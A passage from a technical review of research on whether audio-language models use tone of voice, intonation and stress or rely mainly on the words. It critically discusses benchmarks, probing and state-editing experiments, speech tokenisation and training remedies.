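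The scores seem too low to be explained by the loss of an internal transcript alone, though Billa takes this collapse as proof that the models need one. Sentiment and sarcasm have two possible answers, so a model that had lost the transcript but could still answer would get about half right by guessing. A score of 0% suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers. The erasure covered nine layers and continued while the model wrote its reply, so it may have damaged the model's ability to produce words as well as its record of what the speaker said. Erasing only at the audio positions would separate these two effects.

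A gentler version erased the characters that a probe could read from each frame of audio. Ultravox's score fell from 86.1% to 63.8% on sentiment and from 70.4% to 44.9% on common sense. This is better evidence that text-like information contributes to the answers, because the model could still respond.

The states also retained some prosody. A probe could still recover pitch at the last layer, with an R² of 0.31 in Ultravox and 0.48 in Qwen2-Audio. Erasing pitch and energy lowered Ultravox's score by 4 points on sarcasm and 3 on emotion, and Billa concludes that the model has the acoustic information but barely uses it. But the same erasure lowered its score on sentiment by nearly 16 points, even though tone should hardly matter in that task. Billa suggests that the probe picked up quirks of the task's synthetic voices. If so, the probe may not have isolated prosody.

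### Setting the words against the voice

Agreement with a cascade, which reads only the transcript, is indirect evidence that a model relies on the words alone. A more direct test is to make the words suggest one answer and the voice another, then see which answer the model gives.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, introduced a benchmark called LISTEN, with 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion. In one part, actors say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones. In another, the words and voice agree. A third uses sarcastic sitcom clips, in which they conflict, and a fourth has no words at all, only sounds like laughs and sighs. The models all date from 2025:

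| | Neutral words: audio only | Neutral words: audio and transcript | Sarcasm: audio only | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 41.7% | 36.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0% | 19.8% | 38.5% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3% | 25.3% | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Random guess | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
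| Always the most common emotion | 16.9% | 16.9% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

Most models used some information from the voice when the words were neutral. But on the sarcastic clips and the wordless sounds, every model did worse than a program that always named the most common emotion. The models answered "neutral" far too often, both with neutral words and with no words. Wordless sounds have no words to follow, so "neutral" may partly be a default answer in uncertain cases.

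Qwen2.5-Omni dropped from 34.0% to 19.8% when a transcript was added to the same recording, but the question also changed. One version directed the model to the voice, and the other directed it to both the voice and the words. This kind of difference produced the whole gain in the frustration study, so the drop may not show that words override the voice, although it looks like better evidence because the recording was the same.

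The paper also reports that audio helped with sarcasm. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.8% with text alone and 42.6% with text and audio. The two scores use different answer keys, so the difference doesn't measure improvement on the same question. With text alone, the correct answer was the emotion the words expressed, and with audio it was the one the speaker meant.

*DEAF* (March 2026) extends the method to 2,756 clips. In some, the words conflict with the emotion in the voice, and in others with background sounds or the speaker's apparent age and gender. In an emotion clip at the first level of difficulty, a synthesiser might speak a happy sentence in a sad voice, and the model has to describe the tone of voice. At the second level, the words are neutral but the prompt contains a false description, such as that a sad speaker sounds cheerful. The third level combines conflicting words with a misleading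 prompt.

When only the words conflicted with the tone, the seven models described the emotional tone correctly between 0.4% of the time (GPT-4o-Audio, 2024) and 14.6% (Audio Flamingo 3, 2025). Random guessing among the four tones would be right about 25% of the time, so something was drawing the models to wrong answers. With only the false description, Qwen3-Omni scored highest, at 25.9%. With both, no model exceeded 3.4%. The models were better at judging age and gender from the voice, with up to 72.8% correct when the words conflicted. GPT-4o-Audio got only 0.9%, but refusals counted as wrong, so it may have declined to guess.

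The sensitivity score in *DEAF* doesn't support its conclusion that models perceive the voice but don't rely on it. The score compares two versions of a clip, one with a voice that matches the words and one with a voice that conflicts with them, and counts how often the mark changes between "correct" and either "trap" or "other". A model that uses only the words would answer "happy" to both versions of a happy sentence. That answer is correct for the happy voice and a trap for the sad one, so the mark changes and the model counts as sensitive to sound. GPT-4o-Audio's score of 94% is therefore what one would expect from a model that ignores the voice. *DEAF* also has no human baseline, so some of the synthetic emotions may be hard for anyone to recognise.

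### Whether following the words is a mistake

People rarely describe good news in a miserable voice, so a model that relies on the words will usually be right. Suppose the words alone make sadness nine times as likely as happiness, while the voice, in an unclear recording, makes happiness three times as likely as sadness. Together, they make sadness three times as likely as happiness. A listener who answered "sad" would be weighing the evidence sensibly, even though a benchmark might count the answer as wrong.

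This defence works for a question about how the speaker feels, but not for *DEAF*, where the question is about the tone of voice itself and the words are irrelevant. It also doesn't cover LISTEN's neutral sentences, because "It's eleven o'clock" gives no reason to prefer one emotion to another. Neutral wording makes a fairer test than contradictory wording and is also closer to how most minimal pairs work.

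Conflicts do occur naturally in sarcasm. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* also includes situations where the voice should change a decision without contradicting the words. In one, a debtor says "I can do forty dollars today. That's everything I have until Friday." An agent should process the payment if the caller is calm but offer a hardship review if the caller is sobbing. When the caller's voice warranted a protective action, the 28 systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time, and they overreacted to ordinary calls 12% of the time. The corresponding rates for a cascade that used only the words were 58% and 15%.

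About 20 volunteers who made the same choices didn't lean towards the words, but their instructions told them that the caller's voice mattered. The systems did much better with similar guidance. When items stated the rule to follow, 18 of 23 systems used the audio more than the words-only cascade did, compared with only one when the rule was unstated. Some of the models' preference for words may therefore come from guessing what the task requires.

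It might even be a good guess. Two-thirds of the scored calls in that test contained a relevant cue, but such calls may be rare on a real phone line, and an agent that treated every shaky voice as an emergency would annoy a lot of callers. However, offering an unnecessary hardship review wastes a few minutes, while missing a caller's distress may do real harm, so the most frequent reading isn't always the right one to act on.

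### Passing a benchmark without the audio

Even a high score on a general audio benchmark may depend little on the audio. Foo and colleagues tested eight audio-language models from 2024 and 2025 on three such benchmarks, which cover speech, music and other sounds. They gave each model the written questions and answer options, but no recording or transcript. One item, about the source of a "moo" sound, can be answered from the text alone.

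The models kept 60 to 72% of their usual scores. That figure is easy to misread because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scored 50% with audio and 25% by guessing among four options would have "kept" half its score without knowing anything. Subtracting chance from both scores gives a lower figure:

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Chance | Score kept | Score above chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
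| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 72% | 42% |

So the models could get 29 to 45% of their above-chance score without the sound, which is still a lot for tests of hearing. The speech questions depended on audio more than most, and removing it lowered the models' scores by 25 to 28 points.

Foo and colleagues also cut the clips into pieces and report that, of the items that needed audio, only 3 to 4% needed the whole clip. For the rest, at least one fragment was enough for a correct answer. Guessing could inflate that result, since a model that guessed separately on each of five fragments would get at least one right 76% of the time. If the result is accurate, it matters for intonation, because telling a hint from a contradiction in "You like John" requires the pitch of the whole sentence.

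A test can supply its questions only as audio without requiring a model to interpret tone of voice. Big Bench Audio consists of written reasoning problems that a synthesiser has read aloud, so a transcript contains everything needed to solve them. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists Ming-3.0-audio-flash at 99.8% on it, which shows how well the newest speech models can reason from spoken words but does not measure their grasp of tone.

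Testing a model with only the transcript, as well as with neither audio nor transcript, separates its dependence on the words from its dependence on how they sound. *GlobeAudio* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, did this with Qwen3-Omni-Flash (2025). Replacing the audio with its transcript lowered accuracy by an average of 8.69 percentage points. This drop is a better guide to how much the sound contributed beyond the words than the drop when the model gets neither. StressTest's written controls served a similar purpose for stress.

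### Audio MultiChallenge

Most of these tests use single sentences or short clips. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) uses 452 recorded conversations of three to eight turns, from 47 speakers. In 42 of them, the model has to remember something present only in the sound, such as the speaker's tone or a background noise. For example, heavy rain heard in an early turn should affect a later recommendation about what to wear. A language model marks the final reply against a list of criteria, and the reply passes only if it meets all of them.

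On average, models met 36.5% fewer of the criteria (in relative terms) in these tasks than in tasks that required them to remember words. Scores didn't fall in longer recordings, and Gosai and colleagues think the models often failed to detect the cue at all. The score combines memory for sounds such as rain with memory for tone of voice, so it doesn't show how well models remember prosody in particular.

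The most useful comparison ran the same Gemini models on the recordings and on Whisper transcripts. It divided the conversations into 67 that contained audio cues or interruptions and 385 that did not:

| | 67 audio-dependent tasks: audio | 67 audio-dependent tasks: transcript | Other 385 tasks: audio | Other 385 tasks: transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2025) | 49.3% | 34.3% | 55.6% | 49.9% |
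| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 43.3% | 32.8% | 47.5% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning (2025) | 31.3% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 45.7% |

With the audio, Gemini 3 Pro beat a model that read only the transcript by 15 points on tasks where the sound mattered and by 6 points on the others, which suggests that it used the cues in the sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained nothing from them. The 15-point lead amounts to only ten of the 67 conversations. If, for example, the audio helped in 20 conversations and hurt in 10, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

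GPT-5 (2025), working only from transcripts, passed 35.8% of the audio-dependent tasks, while GPT Realtime (2025), which received the audio, passed 19.4%. A strong language model can often infer a speaker's mood from the rest of the conversation. The comparison also favours transcript-only systems because contributors built the test by talking to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until the model failed, so the conversations were selected for defeating an audio model but not for defeating a transcript-only system.

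Scores have risen since the first results in December 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 54.7%. On Scale Labs' October 2026 leaderboard, the top systems that reply in text were Gemini 3.8 Flash (60.4%), Salesforce's Launa Omni 1 (59.7%) and Gemini 4 Argon (58.4%). Each score has a margin of error of more than 4 points either way, so the order could easily be different. Among systems that reply in speech, GPT-Realtime-2 led with 48.5%, up from 34.7% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 in Scale Labs' April *AudioMultiChallenge* ranking. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* presents this gain as progress in instruction following, reasoning and keeping track of context.

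Those skills would also raise a cascade's score. The leaderboard gives only an overall score, and a system that failed all 42 audio-cue tasks could still reach 91%. The newest models may therefore have improved a lot without getting any better at using the sound.

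## Finding where inside the model the cue is lost

A voice assistant that treats "You're leaving already?" as a statement may have gone wrong at any of three stages, and its answer is the same whichever it was. In work from August 2026, Peng and Nuchged distinguish three faults and match each with a measurement:

| Fault | What happens to the rising pitch | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The encoder or projector doesn't pass it on | A linear probe on the vectors that reach the language model can't separate questions from statements |
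| Misinterpretation | The language model receives it but represents the sentence as a statement | That probe succeeds, but the model's later states don't favour the right category |
| Underuse | The language model represents a question but still answers "statement" | The later states favour the right category, but the answers don't follow |

A better encoder would help only when the cue is lost, not when it is misinterpreted. Misinterpretation may explain why some models took sincere, high-pitched remarks for sarcasm.

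### Following the cue through four models

Peng and Nuchged tested four 2025 models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. For intonation, they used 430 recordings from the IViE corpus, in which 72 speakers read three sentences as both statements and questions. For emotion, they used CREMA-D and VESUS, in which actors say the same sentences in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices. They did not test DeSTA2.5-Audio on CREMA-D because its training data included that dataset, which left eleven combinations of model and dataset.

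They tested the audio path first. Linear probes on the projector's output correctly classified utterances as questions or statements 71 to 81% of the time, depending on the model, for speakers not in the probe's training data. Probes on randomly initialised versions of the same networks were correct 51 to 58% of the time. When classifying emotion from four options, the probes were correct 69 to 92% of the time for every model except Phi-4-Multimodal.

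A probe on Phi-4-Multimodal's projector did no better on emotion than a probe on the untrained network, and Peng and Nuchged classify this as loss. That classification is doubtful for CREMA-D, because a classifier trained on a late state of the language model extracted 0.93 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four emotions, and the language model gets information about the voice only through the projector. The projector probe averages each recording's vectors over time, so it probably missed information that depended on their order.

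Peng and Nuchged next applied the logit lens at the position where the model is about to answer, and kept the layer at which it separated the categories best. At that layer, the AUROC was at least 0.81 in eight of the eleven combinations.

Finally, they measured how much of this showed in the answers. Each model answered the same question in three conditions:

1. It received the transcript, with nothing in it to reveal the cue.
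2. It received the recording.
3. It received the transcript with the cue in words, such as "(asking a question)".

The first score is a floor and the third a practical ceiling. The share of the distance between them that the recording covers is the recovery:

recovery = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with cue − transcript)

On ESD-English, another emotion corpus, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.159 from the transcript, 0.371 from the recording and 0.970 when given the emotion in writing. Its recovery was 0.212/0.811, or 26%. Measured from 0.25, the score expected from guessing among four emotions, the recovery would be only 17%.

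These are the recoveries in the eleven main combinations, with Peng and Nuchged's verdicts:

| | Question or statement (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36%, underuse | 48%, underuse | 24%, partial misinterpretation |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 31%, underuse | 23%, loss | 16%, loss |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30%, underuse | 92%, close to the ceiling | 43%, underuse |
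| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0%, complete underuse | Left out | 59%, underuse |

Seven of the eleven cases are underuse. The one case of misinterpretation rests on a lens AUROC of 0.63, which means the lens detects the emotion weakly but in the right direction. If Qwen2.5-Omni consistently represented happy voices as sad, the AUROC would be below 0.5. The lens also only detects information in a form that matches the output layer, as *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) points out, so Qwen2.5-Omni might represent the emotion in some other form.

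The recoveries on questions are hard to compare with those on emotion because the question scores count only how many question recordings a model labelled as questions. A model that answered "question" more often whenever it received audio would score higher even if it mislabelled more statements. The emotion scores avoid this problem by averaging over all four emotions.

The ceiling is also high because a written cue is never ambiguous. For three of the models, the lens AUROC on questions was 0.81 to 0.83. If the lens scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a model that made the best possible use of such a signal would classify only about 75% of the recordings correctly. So part of the gap to the ceiling comes from a weak representation of the cue, and only the rest comes from failing to use it.

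### Editing the internal state

Peng and Nuchged tested whether the information the lens reads influences the answer. They changed the state at the answer position in the layer where the lens worked best, then let the remaining layers run as usual.

In one version, they averaged the states for questions, averaged the states for statements, and added a multiple α of the difference to a new recording's state:

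new state = old state + α × (average for questions − average for statements)

Without the edit, Qwen2.5-Omni labelled 13.8% of the question recordings as questions. With α at 1, it labelled 73.8% correctly, and with α at 3, it labelled all of them correctly. Peng and Nuchged tested the edit on 18 pairings of a model with a two-way contrast, such as happy versus sad. The edit shifted the answers in the expected direction in all 18 and raised recall to 100% in 15.

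In the other version, they replaced the whole state with one from a recording of the opposite kind. A state from a question made "question" more likely, and a state from a statement made it less likely. Swapping states at the first layer had almost no effect, so disturbing the network doesn't by itself explain the result.

Converted from log-odds, these are the average factors by which each edit multiplied the odds of "question" against "statement":

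| | Adding the direction once | Swapping in a question's state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1.3 | about 1,300 |

Peng and Nuchged state that the edit pushes answers towards one class and doesn't selectively restore the correct ones. At the strengths needed for full recovery, the model also labelled some statements as questions, because adding the same vector to every recording's state gives the model no information about which recordings are questions. A recall of 100% therefore doesn't mean that the model understands intonation. An edit that enlarged whatever difference each recording's state already had would be a better test of whether the model could answer correctly.

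DeSTA2.5's row is odd because the two edits have very different effects. The direction is the average difference between the two kinds of state, so both edits should have roughly the same effect, as they do for Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. Peng and Nuchged don't explain the gap. The large effect of the swap suggests that DeSTA2.5 assigns very different odds to questions and statements. It labelled every recording a statement, but perhaps only because it favoured that answer so strongly that even a thousandfold change in the odds didn't reverse it. Such a bias would be easier to correct than a failure to respond to the cue.

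### Why the evidence on intonation is weaker

The emotion corpora contain thousands of recordings of many sentences, but the intonation results depend on three statement-question pairs. In two of them, "He is on the lilo" and "You remembered the lilies", the statement and question differ only in delivery. The third pairs "We live in Ealing" with "You live in Ealing?", so the pronoun is enough to tell them apart.

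A probe that used only that pronoun would get a third of the recordings right and, by guessing on the rest, reach 67% accuracy. The probes on the projectors scored 71 to 81%. If the pronoun let them classify every recording in its own pair correctly, Qwen2.5-Omni's probe was right about 72% of the time on the other two pairs, and Audio Flamingo 3's only 57%. Testing on new speakers doesn't stop a probe from using the pronoun, because the new speakers read the same sentences.

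The pronoun could explain even more of the results inside the language model. On average, it carries a third of a bit about the answer, and classifiers trained on the late states of Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal and Audio Flamingo 3 extracted 0.23 to 0.41 bits. For Audio Flamingo 3, the 95% interval included zero. On emotion, the strongest combinations yielded 1.49 to 1.75 of 2 bits. Peng and Nuchged write that the intonation results are weaker, but they attribute this to the representation rather than the pronoun.

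DeSTA2.5 differs again. Its late states separated questions from statements perfectly, but the probe on its projector was only 76% accurate, so the language model may have received the cue by another route. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional second input, a written transcript from Whisper's decoder. If Peng and Nuchged ran the model with this option, a question mark in the transcript could explain the perfect separation. Removing the punctuation would show whether it does, but they didn't test this.

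Peng and Nuchged found further evidence for this by training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an internal state as a few active features out of tens of thousands. They compared the features that most affected the answers with measurements of the sound. Some features for emotion correlated with loudness at up to 0.73, but the best features for questions correlated with the slope of F0 at only about 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the variation.

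### Speaking styles that don't reach the answer

In their September 2026 study of seven speaking styles, Koduru and colleagues also followed each style beyond the encoder, using recordings of four speakers who said the same sentences in every style:

| | Best probe | Probe at the last layer | Correct descriptions of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 82% | 79% | 19.7% |
| Chroma-4B (2026) | 85% | 60% | 22.6% |
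| Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | 85% | 74% | 53.7% |

Qwen2-Audio kept nearly all the style information to the end but used it least, while Qwen2.5-Omni lost more of it but used it best. A probe's accuracy in reading a cue is evidently a poor guide to how well the model will report it.

In Chroma, probe accuracy fell to 57% at the entry to a later component and then rose to 80%. Koduru and colleagues suggest that this component reconstructs the style from context. But the sentences are the same in every style, so the words can't indicate which style was used. Information about the style must have been present at the entry in a form the probe couldn't detect, perhaps because this probe also averages over time.

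The scoring probably widens the gap. Koduru and colleagues sorted free-form descriptions by keyword, but their list has no keywords for "enunciated", one of the seven styles. Qwen2-Audio still scored 47% on that style, so "neutral" seems to have counted as correct for both "enunciated" and the default style. If so, a model that always answered "neutral" would have scored 2/7, or 29%, more than Qwen2-Audio or Chroma. The prompt also asked what the person was saying, so a reply that quoted "Happy reading!" could count as "happy" whatever the voice sounded like.

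Qwen2.5-Omni identified 94% of the whispered clips and 85% of the laughing ones, but only 30% of the sad ones and 4% of the confused ones. Of these styles, confusion depends most on intonation, and no model identified more than 6% of the confused clips.

### The leakage ratio

To find out what the tone descriptions depended on, Koduru and colleagues measured how closely they followed the words and how closely they followed the speaking style. They used normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when two things are independent and 1 when each determines the other:

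leakage ratio = NMI(answer, words) / (NMI(answer, words) + NMI(answer, style))

For Qwen2-Audio, the ratio was 0.2335/(0.2335 + 0.0056), or 0.98, so its answers followed the words almost entirely. It described "Go to hell!" as angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles. The ratio was 0.84 for Chroma and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

These values are too high, because there are far more sentences than styles, and a variable with many values shares more information with the answers by chance. Koduru and colleagues repeated the calculation after sorting the sentences into seven groups by vocabulary. The ratio fell to 0.79 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.32 for Chroma and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-Omni. They emphasise that the order of the models stayed the same, but Chroma moved from one side of the halfway point to the other, so their label of "content-driven" for it depends on how one counts the content. (The grouping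 may also go too far, since sentences with similar vocabulary can express different emotions.)

A low ratio doesn't show that the answers are right, either. A model that called all sad speech "sleepy" would follow the style perfectly.

Koduru and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Omni does better because its developers also trained it to produce speech. The idea is that training a model to speak expressively encourages it to retain information about how things sound, whereas training it only to write text does not. Their evidence is a comparison with Qwen2-Audio, which has a similar encoder, but the two models also differ in their projectors, language models and training data. Chroma is also a partial counterexample, because it learned to clone voices but still described tone badly. Testing the idea would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained to produce speech.

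### Whether the model can use what a probe finds

A probe may find information that the model can't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 by deleting the information a probe had found and checking whether the model got worse at its task. The probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how much worse the model got.

A probe can miss information that the model uses, and it can find information that no longer affects the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the states for the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those states, but swapping them no longer changed the answer.

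This objection applies strongly to the speaking-style results. Koduru and colleagues show that a trained classifier can identify a whisper from Qwen2-Audio's states, but not that the language model can. A nonlinear probe at 19 layers found no more information, which rules out the separate concern that the linear probe was missing something. The researchers leave causal tests to later work, so their results fit either a language model that never learned to detect the style or one that detects it but bases its answer on the words.

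Peng and Nuchged have a better answer to it. The logit lens reads only what the model's own output layer can express, and their edits show that changing the state changes the answer. However, they made these edits late in the network, in the layer where the output layer best separates "question" from "statement". Pushing the state towards "question" there may do little more than raise the score of the word itself, which would happen even if the model didn't use intonation earlier.

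Adding a direction can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that editing one direction can activate a pathway that is normally dormant. In one example from that work, cited in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), editing a direction lowered the score of interest by 46.7%, while replacing the entire state at the same place raised it by 8%. Swapping whole states avoids the problem. For Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, Peng and Nuchged's two edits had similar effects on intonation, which is evidence against a dormant pathway explaining the result.

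Both edits show that the state can change the answer. To show that the model normally relies on that state, researchers have to disable part of the model. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) did this for emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They looked for neurons that were more active for one emotion than for the others, and switched off the most selective 0.5%.

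Switching off neurons chosen by the two best methods lowered accuracy on the target emotion by 12 to 15 percentage points, while accuracy on the other emotions changed by 2 points or less on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by about half a point at most. When Zhao and colleagues instead chose the neurons that were active most often, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell by about 35 points on every emotion, a sign of general damage.

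These models rely on specific neurons to name an emotion. It is less clear whether those neurons respond to the voice, because the words in the corpora that Zhao and colleagues used can express the emotion too. A neuron that responded to angry words could produce the same result. Repeating the experiment with the same sentences spoken in different tones would separate the two, and the same design would work for questions and statements. Billa tried something similar by removing pitch and energy from Ultravox, but this also damaged performance on a task where tone hardly matters.

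Another method is to block the route that the cue takes through the model. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) does this for recordings in which the voice contradicts the words. It uses attention knockout, which stops one position in the sequence from attending to another within a chosen range of layers.

### Prosody lost in speech tokens

The models in both studies pass speech to the language model as continuous vectors. Other systems first convert speech into discrete tokens, which a language model can handle much like text, but the conversion can lose prosody.

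A common method is k-means clustering, which sorts the encoder's vectors into a fixed number of clusters, say 500, and replaces each vector with the centre of its cluster. The algorithm chooses centres that keep the vectors as close as possible to their replacements. The vectors differ much more between vowels and consonants than between pitches, so most of the clusters distinguish speech sounds.

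Osakuade and King (2026), in *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, measured how much clustering reduces information about tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words. Before clustering, probes identified Mandarin vowels with an F1 of 0.99 and their tones with an F1 of 0.94. With 500 clusters, the vowel score stayed at 0.99, but the tone score fell to 0.70. In Yorùbá, a West African language, the tone score fell from 0.92 to 0.77.

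Increasing the number of clusters from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the Mandarin score only from 0.80 to 0.87, and every cluster adds an item to the language model's vocabulary. Clustering twice worked better. Osakuade and King first used 50 clusters to capture the speech sounds, then subtracted the cluster centres and sorted what was left into 450 more clusters. With these 500 clusters, the tone score rose to 0.79 in Mandarin and 0.83 in Yorùbá. They expect intonation and stress to be affected in the same way but didn't test either.

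Vigneaux and Cole (2026), in *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes*, tested intonation in Mimi, the encoder that supplies tokens to the spoken dialogue model Moshi. Each tune combines a pitch accent, a phrase accent and a boundary tone, and each of these can be high or low, which gives eight tunes. Thirty people had imitated all eight on sentences such as "They honored Melanie", and earlier work had shown that speakers reliably distinguish five groups of these tunes.

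Linear probes separated rising from falling tunes with 74 to 89% accuracy, depending on the tunes. Accuracy fell to 45% when they had to choose among the five groups and 31% among the eight tunes. Always guessing one of the largest groups would score about 25% on the five-group task. A system built on Mimi may therefore be able to tell a plain question from a statement but struggle to distinguish the three readings of "You like John", which all end in a rise.

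Conversion to tokens explains only part of the loss. Probes on Mimi's vectors before conversion did only as well as probes on the tokens, or somewhat better, so much of the detail was already missing or hard to read. The probes also averaged the vectors across the last word, with adjustable weights, which may have blurred the shape of the melody. Nonlinear probes did about a quarter better on the five groups, but Vigneaux and Cole still describe this as far from human performance.

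Mimi describes each moment with eight tokens, and its developers trained the first to match the speech encoder WavLM. Researchers often call this token "semantic" and the others "acoustic". Vigneaux and Cole found more information about the tunes in the first acoustic token than in the semantic one, although intonation conveys part of a speaker's meaning. A developer who kept only the semantic token to save computation would lose some of the information about intonation.

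Tokens can also respond more to a change of speaker than to a change in pitch. In *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025) raised the pitch of single words by 15%. With 2,000 clusters on the last layer of HuBERT, a widely used speech encoder, this changed 13% of the word's tokens. When a different person read the same sentence, 71% of the tokens changed, though the timing and pronunciation also differed. A language model would have to detect emphasis among much larger differences between voices.

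Most of the encoders were more sensitive to emphasis on one word, which is how sentence stress works, than to the same change across the whole sentence. Clustering emotional speech instead of neutral reading also usually made the tokens somewhat more sensitive to pitch. But a changed token only shows that something changed, and Onda and colleagues leave open whether a model could tell from it which word the speaker stressed.

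They didn't test duration, because developers often merge repeated tokens into one to shorten the sequence, which deletes much of the information about how long each sound lasted. Recordings of a speaker who draws out "reviewers" in "professional reviewers and authors" and one who doesn't may then be converted to the same tokens, so the language model never receives the lengthening that marks the phrase boundary.

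## Training and engineering remedies

The right remedy depends on whether a model loses, misinterprets or underuses the cue. Rewarding good answers, for example, won't bring back a cue that never reached the language model. Developers have tried four main remedies:

| Remedy | Fault it can repair | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the cue separately and write it into the transcript | All three, because the language model no longer has to get the cue from the audio | Answers are much worse with the detector's labels than with correct ones |
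| Fine-tune on speech whose meaning depends on the cue | Misinterpretation and underuse, and some loss if training includes the encoder | The model finds special meanings in ordinary speech |
| Add prosody vectors to the transcript | Loss | The model identifies the speaker better, but not the meaning |
| Reward answers that rely on the sound | Misinterpretation and underuse | Explanations mention the voice more, but the answers don't change with it |

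### Writing the cue into the transcript

A developer can give the language model a fuller transcript without changing the model itself. A separate program detects the cue and writes it next to the words, like the "(asking a question)" that Peng and Nuchged added in the written version they used as a ceiling.

What such notes can express depends on how long a stretch of speech they describe. *Beyond Text* (2026) measures volume, pitch and speaking rate over a whole utterance, along with how much each varies, and converts the six values into words from "very low" to "very high". These would help to distinguish a flat "Really" from a lively one. But they don't show where in the utterance a change occurs, so "I didn't take YOUR book" and "I didn't take your BOOK" could get identical descriptions. Marks on individual words show which one is stressed, and a slash could show a phrase boundary. The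 three contours of "You like John" would need a description of the whole melody.

A plain mark also omits how uncertain the detector was, just as a transcript omits the chance that "wait" was "weight". ProSarc, the sarcasm detector by Singh and colleagues, estimates its own uncertainty, and this estimate tracks disagreement between human annotators. Such a detector could leave out the mark when its uncertainty is high, since people would probably disagree about those cases too.

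The language model still has to interpret the stress marks. When Yosha and colleagues tested this on StressTest, GPT-4o did almost as well with marks from the stress detector WhiStress as with correct ones. Using WhiStress's marks instead of correct ones lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B (2024) from 73.3% to 65.5%, and that of Qwen-7B-Chat (2023) from 61.4% to 50.9%, which is no better than guessing.

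Computing power is a small part of the cost. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained their speech classifiers on about 33,000 utterances, and all the experiments in their study, including those on text, took 58.5 hours on graphics processors. Labels cost more than computing power when people have to provide them, and each cue needs its own labels.

### Stress detectors in other languages and emotions

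An emphasis detector is only useful if it also works on voices unlike those in its training data. *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?* (Wei, Aneja and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10,000 recordings by 202 voice actors, in seven languages and 34 emotions or styles. Ten native speakers marked the emphasised words in each recording.

Emotion made little difference to the detectors' accuracy. When Wei and colleagues trained WhiStress on high-energy emotions such as anger and tested it on low-energy ones such as sadness, it labelled 90.8% of words correctly, compared with 91.2% after training on low-energy speech. It did equally well when trained on low-energy emotions and tested on high-energy ones. EmphaClass, another detector, scored 85.7% in both directions.

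These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because only 17 to 22% of the words in each emotion were emphasised, and a program that never marked a word would score about 78 to 83%. WhiStress still made roughly half as many errors as that program would, but EmphaClass improved on it far less. Better evidence comes from a version in which the detectors predicted the degree of emphasis, and their scores correlated with the listeners' at 0.81 to 0.85.

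The same caution applies to detectors trained on synthetic speech. The original WhiStress, trained on synthetic speech, scored 88.1% on the English recordings, and EmphaClass scored 79.8%. A program that marked no words as stressed could probably match the EmphaClass score, although Wei and colleagues describe the transfer as strong in both directions.

Language mattered more. Detectors trained on one language did worse on distant languages, with the largest drop between European languages and Mandarin. Mandarin listeners also agreed less with one another (kappa 0.29, compared with 0.52 for Brazilian Portuguese). Training on all the languages together often matched or beat training on one, and most of the benefit came from the first few thousand recordings.

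Listeners had to mark at least one word as emphasized in every recording, so a detector trained on their labels may tend to find emphasis in plain statements. A language model given the detector's output could then infer a contrast the speaker never intended.

### Stress-17k

Instead of adding a detector, Yosha and colleagues taught an audio-language model to interpret stress itself. They built a training set, Stress-17k, in four steps:

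1. **Sentences.** GPT-4o received a domain, a topic and a sentence type, and wrote a sentence whose meaning changes with the stress. It explained both meanings, then shortened the explanations into two answer options.
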